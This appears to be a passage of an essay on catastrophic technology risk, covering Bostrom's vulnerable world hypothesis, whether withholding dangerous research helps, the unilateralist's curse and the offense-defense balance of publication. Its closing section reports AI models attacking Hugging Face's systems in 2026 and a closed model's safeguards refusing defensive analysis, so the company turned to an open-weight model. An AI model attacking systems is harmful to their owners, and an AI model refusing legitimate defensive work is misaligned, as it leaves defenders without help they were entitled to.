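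Two of their other stories fit that claim better. In one, governments program fleets of drones to counterattack whenever a rival crosses certain lines, and the automatic responses escalate into a world war that leaders cannot easily stop and would look weak for trying to. In the other, robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace crops because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve or die from other side effects, though nobody intends to kill them.

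### Where better morals would help

Better morals would do more to prevent attacks by states than attacks by lone destroyers. Only a few states may be able to launch a devastating first strike, so a change of attitude in two governments could remove most of the danger. Bostrom remarks that the "safe first strike" case would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. To stop lone destroyers, morals would have to improve in nearly all of several thousand people whom nobody can identify in advance, and in every one of them for the most destructive weapons.

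Moral enhancement would therefore do little directly about the tiny fraction of people who worried Persson and Savulescu. Bostrom allows that it could help indirectly, because a slightly more benevolent population might find it easier to cooperate and support stronger institutions.

Better morals would also do little where many people each contribute a small amount of damage. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of us. If people became so altruistic that tempting half of them took a saving of 2%, this would help only with technologies that save people between 1% and 2%.

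### Policing and world government

Bostrom also doubts that giving up technology could solve the problem. Stopping all technological development would mean permanent stagnation, which he considers an existential catastrophe itself. He supports avoiding especially dangerous research and speeding up protective technologies, but concludes that only two changes would give civilization a general ability to survive black balls.

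One is extremely effective preventive policing, in which states would monitor everyone closely enough to stop a person who had begun to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. The tag's Orwellian name is deliberate. AI programs analyze the recordings and pass anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP.

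The harm to liberty would be far greater. Bostrom expects that in the "easy nukes" world, after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

The other change is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have powerful reasons to refuse. In the "safe first strike" case, a world authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. Some dangers would call for both changes. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone else at risk. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory provide this governance by imposing its will on other states, much as Russell had imagined in 1924.

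He argues that waiting until a black ball appears would be risky, because such systems take years to build and there might be only days or hours of warning. He cites the Cold War as evidence of how slowly states respond. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, and the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons.

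Bostrom doesn't go as far as recommending that we build the Panopticon, though people often read him that way. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He calls the hypothesis a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. His argument is about what it would take to survive a black ball. He lists some of the dangers of both remedies but doesn't weigh them against the benefits, so he leaves open whether we should adopt them.

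### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look random. He argues that engineers build new technologies in steps, usually out of existing ones, so researchers could map the possible technologies and find the black balls before anyone draws them. A good mechanic with a rough map of how a car's parts work together routinely finds the fault among thousands of them, though the search would look hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars. He thinks it would make more sense to steer technological development at its source than to let dangerous inventions appear and then watch everyone who might use them.

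Bostrom suggests that we may get some idea of how dangerous a technology is before we invent it, and he advises researchers to avoid several that already look dangerous. But such forecasts are least reliable where we most need them, because nobody has yet seen what he calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Rutherford knew as much about the atom as anyone alive, and he still dismissed the idea of getting power from it as "moonshine". Good forecasts would also be an information hazard, since the "apocalyptic residual", Bostrom's term for people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, could use them to find dangerous technologies.

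Expertise can also mislead. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes Admiral William Leahy, a former physics and chemistry teacher who declared as "an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown. But once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them might start a blaze that drew oxygen from the carbon dioxide and spread across the planet. Nielsen hasn't checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for ages without anyone suspecting it.

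Nielsen grants that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. Even if a cheap invention wiped us out, that would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He thinks many enthusiasts for technology take the friendly view for granted. What we already know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make either view more or less plausible, but it doesn't give us a probability.

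The urn is also misleading because it treats each ball's color as fixed. As Nielsen points out, fire is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. Defenders of free and rapid progress can argue from this that if every dangerous technology has an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine for an engineered virus, faster progress would shorten the time we spend exposed. If a weapon carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year until its antidote arrives, the total risk is about 18% over a ten-year wait and about 10% over a five-year wait. On this view, political and scientific freedom protects us, because many independent researchers are more likely to find the antidote in time than a state that decides which research to allow.

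This is a good argument against slowing all research equally, but it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that an antidote always exists, but Bostrom thinks there may never be one for nuclear weapons. The second is that inventing an antidote is enough, but a vaccine, for example, still has to reach billions of people. If manufacturing and delivery take up most of the wait, faster research does little to shorten it.

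### The danger from the state

The remedies could also cause the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent. A world government with complete surveillance would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it a reason to crush dissent and hold back inventions that might strengthen its opponents. It might also develop the most dangerous weapons for its own use. Its subjects could not flee abroad or hope for help from a rival state.

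Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that a bad regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a note, he describes how rulers with AI police and robot workers might be able to kill much of their own population without facing revolt or economic collapse, though he thinks they would often have less reason to. Killing 15% of humanity would count as devastation by his definition.

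To reduce the danger, he suggests building the surveillance system in advance but leaving most of it switched off. Several independent bodies would have to consent before anyone could use it, and officials would see only the information they needed. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a much worse one built in a panic. This point deserves some weight, since frightened governments do grab powers quickly. Still, a ready-made system would be very useful to anyone planning to seize power, and he concedes that building it means accepting some risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

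Nielsen is more hopeful that someone could design surveillance that protects liberty. He proposes work on "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He is surprised by how little harm Apple and Google seem to have done to individuals, although Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens. The comparison is only mildly reassuring, because Apple, unlike the officers of a Panopticon, cannot imprison anyone. He adds that existing surveillance systems operate with little outside oversight, so their designers have hardly tried to prevent abuse. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, but he has not yet offered a design.

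Ćirković also worries that surveillance might create more of the people it is supposed to catch. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If oppression radicalizes people in this way, a gradual expansion of surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing people they have already affected.

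A novel is weak evidence for how often this happens. Bostrom's arithmetic also implies that if halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 percentage points of risk, doubling it adds only about that much. Deradicalization has the same limits as other attempts to shrink the residual. The effect would matter most where few people have the means to cause a catastrophe, or where oppression multiplied the residual many times over.

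The case for total surveillance is strongest if everyone can already get the means of mass destruction, as in the "easy nukes" scenario. Where those means still depend on scarce equipment or skills, governments can monitor these instead of monitoring everybody. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that members of the public don't own the machines. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time. But they would restrict liberty far less than making everyone wear a camera, and governments could adopt them without first settling whether there is an undiscovered technology that would, by default, destroy civilization.

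## The case that one researcher's restraint changes little

Governments can inspect DNA suppliers and laboratories once they know what to look for, but the researcher who finds something dangerous usually knows first. For a while, the only safeguard is that person's willingness to stop work or keep quiet. According to the replaceability argument, this safeguard does very little, because somebody else will soon find the same thing.

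### Discoveries made more than once

Much in the history of science supports the argument. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that different people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. (Roughly) Daily (2025) gives the example of the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain each invented in the 1930s. Neither man could have kept jet aircraft out of the Second World War by stopping his own work.

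The sociologist Merton gave the usual explanation for multiple discoveries in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). Discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. His earlier paper, *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), had shown that people had kept rediscovering this idea for centuries.

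Some writers go further and hold that technology follows a course of its own. According to *Social Change*, an analysis of Ogburn's theory, he held that culture develops by its own laws and gives inventors the materials and concepts that make the next invention inevitable. Kelly (2010) suggests that if history were replayed, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order, and that inventors are nearly interchangeable. But The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* argues that people who look back on a chain of coincidences too readily conclude that the discovery was "in the air".

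Even the most famous example of independent discovery involves a long delay, which weakens its support for the argument. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, we would now be celebrating Wallace if Darwin had died on his voyage. But Darwin had the idea in 1838 and published it only after Wallace wrote to him with the same idea in 1858. Darwin's idea was not a weapon, but someone trying to keep a weapon secret would consider a twenty-year delay a great success.

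We also can't judge how common coincidences are from a list of them, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that try to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, this happens to about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where nearly every team deposits its protein models in the same database, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of the proteins. The rate was far lower among US patents. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, in a period when it received 6.3 million applications that it later granted.

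Clancy uses these figures to estimate how long an idea would stay undiscovered if the person who had it dropped it. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). The replaceability argument is therefore probably false for most research.

The case is stronger for important research, which attracts more people. The most popular group of related proteins in the structural biology data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10% rather than 2% or 3%, the chance that an idea stays undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12%. Clancy concludes that science has a lot of redundancy in its most important ideas but not in the details.

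This matters for dangerous research because a rival may reach the general idea long before working out the recipe. Withholding the recipe may therefore achieve more than trying to hide the idea. Withholding would achieve the most when nobody else thought the result worth looking for. But the person who finds such a result may not see its importance either, and so may have no reason to withhold it.

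Clancy also gives an example of important work that no one else repeated. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. After the Cold War, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

### How much time restraint buys

A simple model shows how the number of rivals affects the delay. Suppose that k teams are working independently on a discovery, and that each makes it at a constant rate r of 0.1 a year, which means close to a 10% chance in any one year. Together they have a rate of rk, so the first discovery comes after 1/(rk) years on average. If one team refuses to do the work, the average becomes 1/(r(k − 1)). The refusal therefore delays the discovery by

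1/(r(k − 1)) − 1/(rk) = 1/(rk(k − 1)).

Now suppose the team makes the discovery first and withholds it. One of the other k − 1 teams will then make it an average of 1/(r(k − 1)) years later.

| Number of teams | Average delay from refusing to do the work | Average delay from withholding a finished result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 6 months | 2½ years |
| 20 | 10 days | 6 months |

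Withholding a result gains k times as much as refusing to start the work, because a team that refuses to start would have come first only one time in k. The rest of the time, its refusal changes nothing. A team that already has the result knows that nobody else has announced it. So "others will do it anyway" is a fairly good excuse for joining the work in a crowded field, but a weaker one for publishing the result.

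The model assumes that all teams are equally fast. If one of the five teams worked four times as fast as each of the others, its refusal would delay the discovery by fifteen months instead of six. The leading laboratory in a field is therefore harder to replace than an ordinary one, and has less right to argue that others would make the discovery anyway.

Several things that the model omits would shorten the delay:

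- **Leaks.** Staff talk, and spies steal. If a withheld result has a 0.2 yearly rate of leaking, the ten-year delay with two teams falls to 1/(0.1 + 0.2), or three years and four months.
- **Hints.** Rivals who learn or guess that a thing is possible will try harder to do it. If this doubles their rate, the ten years become five.
- **Rivals who speed up.** When a team gives up a project, its staff and funding may go to the other teams. If all of them do, the combined rate stays the same and the refusal delays nothing.

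The discovery rate may also change for reasons unrelated to rivals. Clancy points out that rediscovery could become more likely as related knowledge grows, or less likely as researchers move on to other topics.

### Is "someone else will do it" an excuse?

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (2003) considers a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover observes that a hired killer or a police torturer could correctly say the same. Few of us would accept the excuse from them, yet it is hard to say what is wrong with it if we judge actions by their results.

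Glover separates this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He answers that claim with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village. Each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later, the bandits have moral doubts, so each instead takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that if a hundred acts together do a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of it.

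He also warns against judging what we can do by the size of the whole problem. Suppose, for example, that a weapon carries a 2% yearly risk of killing 1.2 billion people until a defense arrives ten years from now. Delaying the weapon by ten days would lower the total risk by less than a twentieth of a percentage point, but would still save roughly half a million lives on average. These numbers are only an illustration, and the delay would also postpone any good the technology did.

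None of this answers the weapons scientist's argument, because if someone just as able replaces him, the harm is the same size without him. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejects the common response of asking what would happen if everyone did as the scientist does. We have to describe the act fully, including the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If every qualified scientist took such a job under that condition, nothing would change. Leaving other people's behavior out of the description could lead to terrible advice. For example, a state that disarmed because it would be good if all states did so might be destroyed by one that hadn't.

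Glover finds an appeal to side effects more promising. A scientist who turns down the job can look for more useful work, whereas the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. The refusal may make weapons research slightly less respectable among colleagues, and the scientist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible has to deceive people every day, and may start to deceive people outside work too.

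Side effects don't always decide the matter. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family and almost no chance of other work, whose refusal nobody would notice. Bernard Williams had described a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist with young children and no job, is offered a post in a laboratory for chemical and biological warfare. He opposes such research, but if he refuses, the post will go to a more zealous rival. On the delay model, George's refusal would bring the weapon closer. Williams objected that if only results mattered morally, George should take the job, and his deepest convictions would be just one more thing to weigh.

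Glover discusses a related idea, which he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said a brave person can refuse to take part in a lie, even if the lie goes on to rule the world. Glover admires people who live this way but thinks their refusal to do wrong may harm others. He discusses another of Williams's examples, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visiting foreigner will shoot one. Williams said only that it was not obvious the visitor should accept. Glover thinks a visitor who refused in order to preserve his integrity would be valuing it too highly, and that we can admire someone's character without thinking the decision right.

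An appeal to complicity is harder to dismiss. If three men push a car over a cliff with someone inside, all three are guilty, even if two could have managed it. In the same way, a scientist who helps to build a weapon shares responsibility for it even if the project didn't need him. This seems right, and it explains our reaction to the hired killer. But it only establishes who is to blame for a catastrophe, and a researcher who wants to prevent one still has to ask whether refusing would do so.

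### When everyone uses the excuse

"Someone else will do it" is also partly true because people believe it. Suppose six chemists could make a weapon, and each would refuse if confident that the other five would too. If each expects the others to accept, all six accept, and each can cite the other five as proof. The same chemists would all refuse to make the same weapon if each expected the others to refuse, and they would be just as right.

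Publicity is therefore important, since nobody can rely on a refusal they haven't heard about. Leo Szilard tried to arrange a collective silence among physicists before the Second World War. AI companies that say their rivals would carry on without them help to create that situation. Still, a collective refusal is fragile. In the example, the first chemist to doubt the others has a reason to accept, and a seventh who wants the weapon to exist would ruin the agreement.

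Glover uses the word "spiral" for cases where the number of people doing something influences how many others do it. A currency collapses this way, because each person who stops buying it gives others less confidence in it. A scientist's refusal might start a spiral or keep one going. But Glover admits that we usually cannot tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow, so refusing gives the scientist only a chance of having an effect.

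Glover also considers what would happen if his way of reasoning became popular. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, explains the worry that people would use it to rationalize all sorts of terrible behavior. Glover would keep such reasoning secret in the few cases where he thinks that would have better results. He adds that thoughtful people would notice if too many people used the excuse, and would correct for it. That is optimistic for weapons research, where people work in secret and may not learn how many others made the same choice until the weapon exists.

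### Two scientists who refused

After the bombing of Hiroshima, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), refused to send a copy of an earlier paper to a researcher at an aircraft company who had asked for it. The *Atlantic Monthly* published his reply in 1947. He wrote that providing scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent, and that he did not expect to publish any more work that militarists could use to do damage. He conceded that the researcher could get the paper with enough effort, so Wiener could "only protest pro forma". But he was glad it was hard to find, because this gave him a chance to raise the moral question.

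Wiener thus accepted the replaceability argument for the paper itself, but refused anyway because of what Glover would call side effects. The company probably had to do little more than search some libraries as a result. But the refusal gave other scientists an example, and Wiener was famous enough for them to hear of it, though nobody can say how many followed it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the American atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos in 1944, once it had become apparent that Germany would not build one. The United States used the bomb the next year, and it is hard to believe that losing one physicist noticeably delayed such a large project. Because the project was secret, his departure could not serve as a public example at the time.

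Most of what Rotblat achieved by leaving came later. He turned to the medical uses of nuclear physics and worked with Bertrand Russell on the manifesto of 1955 that led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss nuclear weapons. He and the conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His departure may have given him some of his authority, but this kind of work didn't require leaving the bomb project. Szilard stayed, petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, and later founded an arms control organization.

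### If everything comes anyway, the order still matters

Even if every invention arrives sooner or later, the order in which they arrive still matters. A civilization that has a vaccine before the engineered virus is in a much better position than one that gets the virus first. Bostrom has promoted differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

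Suppose, in the delay model, that k teams are working on a weapon and m on a defense, all at the same rate. Each team is equally likely to be the first to succeed, so the chance that the defense comes first is m/(k + m). With twenty teams on each side, it is 50%. If one weapons team quits, the chance rises to 20/39, or 51.3%. If that team switches to the defense instead, it rises to 21/40, or 52.5%. A refusal that delays the weapon by only ten days can therefore raise that chance by more than a percentage point, and switching to the defense nearly doubles the gain.

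Replaceability applies to protective work too, since others might have done it anyway. But dangerous technologies with military or commercial value tend to attract many researchers, while protective work may attract few. By the earlier formula, leaving a field of twenty teams delays its discovery by ten days, while joining a field with only one team brings its discovery forward by five years. A researcher who believes the replaceability argument should see this as a strong reason to look for neglected protective work.

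It is hard to know which technologies are protective. A vaccine protects the public from an engineered virus, but it could also protect an attacker who vaccinated his own side before releasing the virus. A missile shield may encourage its owner to strike first. Other defenses, such as better ventilation or fire-resistant buildings, give an attacker little help. The order in which technologies are developed also makes no difference if no defense against a weapon is possible.

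### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous release can happen even if everyone is careful and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The unilateralist's curse is that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone, and that person is the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

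Suppose that 20 laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging that an AI model is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one laboratory promised never to release the model, that chance would fall only to 62%. If all 20 cut their chance of error to 0.5%, the chance of a release would fall below 10%.

These figures assume that the laboratories make mistakes independently, but real laboratories read the same papers and use many of the same safety tests. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 5%, so the true chance probably lies between 5% and the figure for independent mistakes. Shared mistakes also make agreement among the laboratories less reassuring.

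Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good become more reluctant to do so, by enough to eliminate the group's bias. The first of the three ways they suggest to follow it is for people to share their evidence and reasoning. This is a poor option when the information itself is dangerous, and people may still disagree after sharing it.

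Researchers can also discount their own judgment, as sensible bidders do. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize, so bidders should ask what the prize is worth if everyone else values it less. A researcher can likewise ask how good it would be to publish if everyone else who could do so has decided against it. In one of the paper's examples, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should wait until the estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error in such estimates, and with four, until it is at least equal to that error. This reasoning needs no communication, though Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do it in practice.

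The remaining option is to defer to the group and "comply in action, defy in thought". People could obey existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot safely consult one another, imagine how a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. Nobody would adopt that rule, but it shows that the group only needs to keep its most optimistic member from deciding every time, and that whoever decides need not be especially wise.

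One objection is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, adds that a 2013 draft of the paper conceded that, under the principle, Galileo might have had to stop promoting the view that the Earth goes around the Sun. On this view, conformity is already far too strong, and a principle in favor of it would slow progress in nearly every field.

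Bostrom and colleagues accept that defiance may have done more good than harm so far, but add that people may remember its successes better than its failures. They also suggest that the unilateralist's curse may have been useful because it offset an excessive respect for authority. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so there may be much less of that respect to offset.

The forum post also claims, more narrowly, that well-meaning individuals hardly ever share weapons technology because the dangers of doing so are so well understood. But Bostrom and colleagues describe a case where some did. In the late 1970s, when probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, the staff of the *Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that secrecy let a small security elite control nuclear policy, and that ending this secrecy was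 worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know whether the staff were wrong.

In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) offers a better way to limit the principle. He agrees with the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. He argues that the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with very rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He gives future AI as an example of all three. Under this limit, Galileo would be free to publish, but a laboratory should still hesitate before releasing a pathogen or a powerful model.

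The principle also assumes that people are trying to serve the common good. A company that expects to profit from a release has a reason to overestimate its safety and little reason to defer to a majority that wants it to wait. Laws can force such a company to wait, but national laws leave the same problem between countries, because the country most optimistic about the technology is likely to allow it.

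Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should have a vote. If only those able to carry out the act can vote, the result may favor going ahead, because people who gave up the work as a bad idea would be excluded. A scientist who refuses to work on a dangerous technology would have no say in whether others release it. Everyone the release would affect could vote instead, but they would have to know enough about the secret to judge it.

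## The case for sharing the knowledge widely

Sharing dangerous knowledge widely avoids having to choose who gets a vote on it. Many people think this would also be safer. Much of their case goes back to an argument in 2000 about whether the world should give up certain kinds of research.

### Joy and his critics

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued for limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared what people might do with genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule). A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and explodes only once. An engineered virus, or a tiny machine that builds copies of itself, could spread around the world from a single release, and whoever made it might need little besides knowledge. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction"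 and thought it would give extreme individuals more power than weapons of mass destruction had given states.

Joy didn't expect defenses to solve the problem. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a shield of microscopic machines to attack dangerous ones, like an immune system for the planet. Joy answered that such a shield could attack living things by mistake, as immune systems sometimes do. He thought defenses against engineered organisms and robots would come too late, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He concluded that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, by which he meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

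Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. These weapons took great effort to create, but terrorists or hostile states could then have copied them easily. A treaty banning them followed in 1972. Joy admitted that a ban on commercial technologies would be harder to check, because inspectors would need to see company secrets and tell forbidden research from legitimate research. The precedent is also weaker than he suggests, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran a large biological weapons program.

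The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied the same year in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that people with cancer would lose future treatments. Nobody could simply halt nanotechnology, because it came from countless separate efforts to make things smaller. A ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise". He didn't say how this would affect defense, but it implies that law-abiding scientists would know too little about the weapons to protect anyone from them.

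Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which people had feared might destroy computer networks. He estimated that the damage they did was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers, and he expected people to respond much more strongly to something that could kill them. But average losses from computer viruses are weak evidence about a danger whose worst case is the end of civilization, because the owner of an infected computer can usually wipe it and start again.

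Kurzweil, too, wanted some limits. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule that engineers should never build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He also liked a design in which self-copying machines would have to get their instructions from a secure central server. Somebody would have to run that server, so his plan also relies on a guardian. He and Joy both accepted that people should give up something, but they disagreed about how much.

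Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected to Joy's forecast itself, accusing him of "tunnel vision" for following a technology into the future while ignoring how society would respond to it. Thomas Malthus had made this mistake when he calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. The population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. In 1974, nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had around 100. Genetically modified crops also looked unstoppable in the 1990s, until protesters, regulators and shoppers held them back.

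Brown and Duguid added that the networks that spread a threat can also spread the remedy, as when the internet distributes fixes for computer viruses and helps investigators find their source. They warned that exaggerating a danger can also do harm, as when people used Malthus's forecast to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

These are good reasons to doubt that disaster is inevitable, but most of the examples concern technologies that needed customers, permits or large factories. Someone who releases a virus needs none of these, so society has fewer chances to stop them. Skeptics can also misjudge where technology is heading. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, and AI models have long passed that point. Joy also misjudged nanotechnology, where he thought a breakthrough to machines that could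 assemble almost anything was quite likely within 20 years.

Brown and Duguid also noted that a warning can prevent the disaster it predicts by getting people to act. They hoped Joy's warning would do this, and they thought this made him all the more right to raise the alarm. So their reply is not a reason to ignore him.

### When publication helps the defender

Many advocates of openness argue that publishing research helps defenders more than attackers. This idea comes from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then tell everyone. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the conditions under which this is true.

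Publishing a result does little harm if attackers would have found it anyway or cannot use it. Publication helps attackers most if they are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it. It helps defenders if they didn't already know about the weakness and more people will now work on it. A solution also has to exist and reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost.

A simple model shows how these conditions combine. Suppose that attackers have a probability p of finding a weakness by themselves, and that defenders would take a time T to fix it without publication. Publication tells every attacker, but it cuts the time to t. If a weakness that attackers know about does the same damage every month until someone fixes it, publication reduces the expected damage when

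t < pT.

For a software flaw, p might be 50%, T twelve months and t one month. Publication then cuts the expected exposure from six months to one. For a pathogen recipe, p might be 5%, T twenty years and t five years, so publication raises the expected exposure from one year to five. If no defense is possible, t is as long as T, and publication can only help attackers. These numbers are illustrative, but differences like these can make the same policy sensible in one field and reckless in another. Researchers warn the software maker first because t is close to zero if the fix is ready before attackers hear of the flaw.

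Shevlane and Dafoe give examples of weaknesses that are easy to fix once published and others that are hard to fix. Programmers can often fix software within weeks, and many computers install the fix automatically. Locks take longer to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy he knew of was to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to replace their locks one building at a time. Publishing nuclear research in the 1960s would have been even worse, because a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb without helping anyone build a better bunker.

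Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI would be more like the lock problem. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognize each other by voice, and no software update can change that. Detecting AI output is not an easy solution either. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others build defenses. When the team filtered out the articles a detector recognized, the rest were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They left out the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh this harm.

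They also thought that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication because another group will soon publish the same thing. Glover rejected a similar question as a guide for a lone scientist, since other scientists may not go along, but the question is sensible for a field that is setting its own rules.

AI models have since become much better at working with software, where quick fixes give defenders an advantage. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company first tried to analyze the attack with Fable 5, one of Anthropic's closed models, but the model's safeguards did not identify the work as defensive. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to a Hugging Face manager quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft,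 Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

The incident shows that withholding can hurt defenders, who may need help at once and have no time to prove their good intentions. But attackers can also download GLM 5.2, and Hugging Face might have done just as well with a closed model if Anthropic had approved the company in advance for security work. A developer also can't release a general model's weights for one purpose only. If the model can help with both cybersecurity and biology, releasing it may let a company repair its servers in a day but also help someone make a pathogen that has no vaccine.

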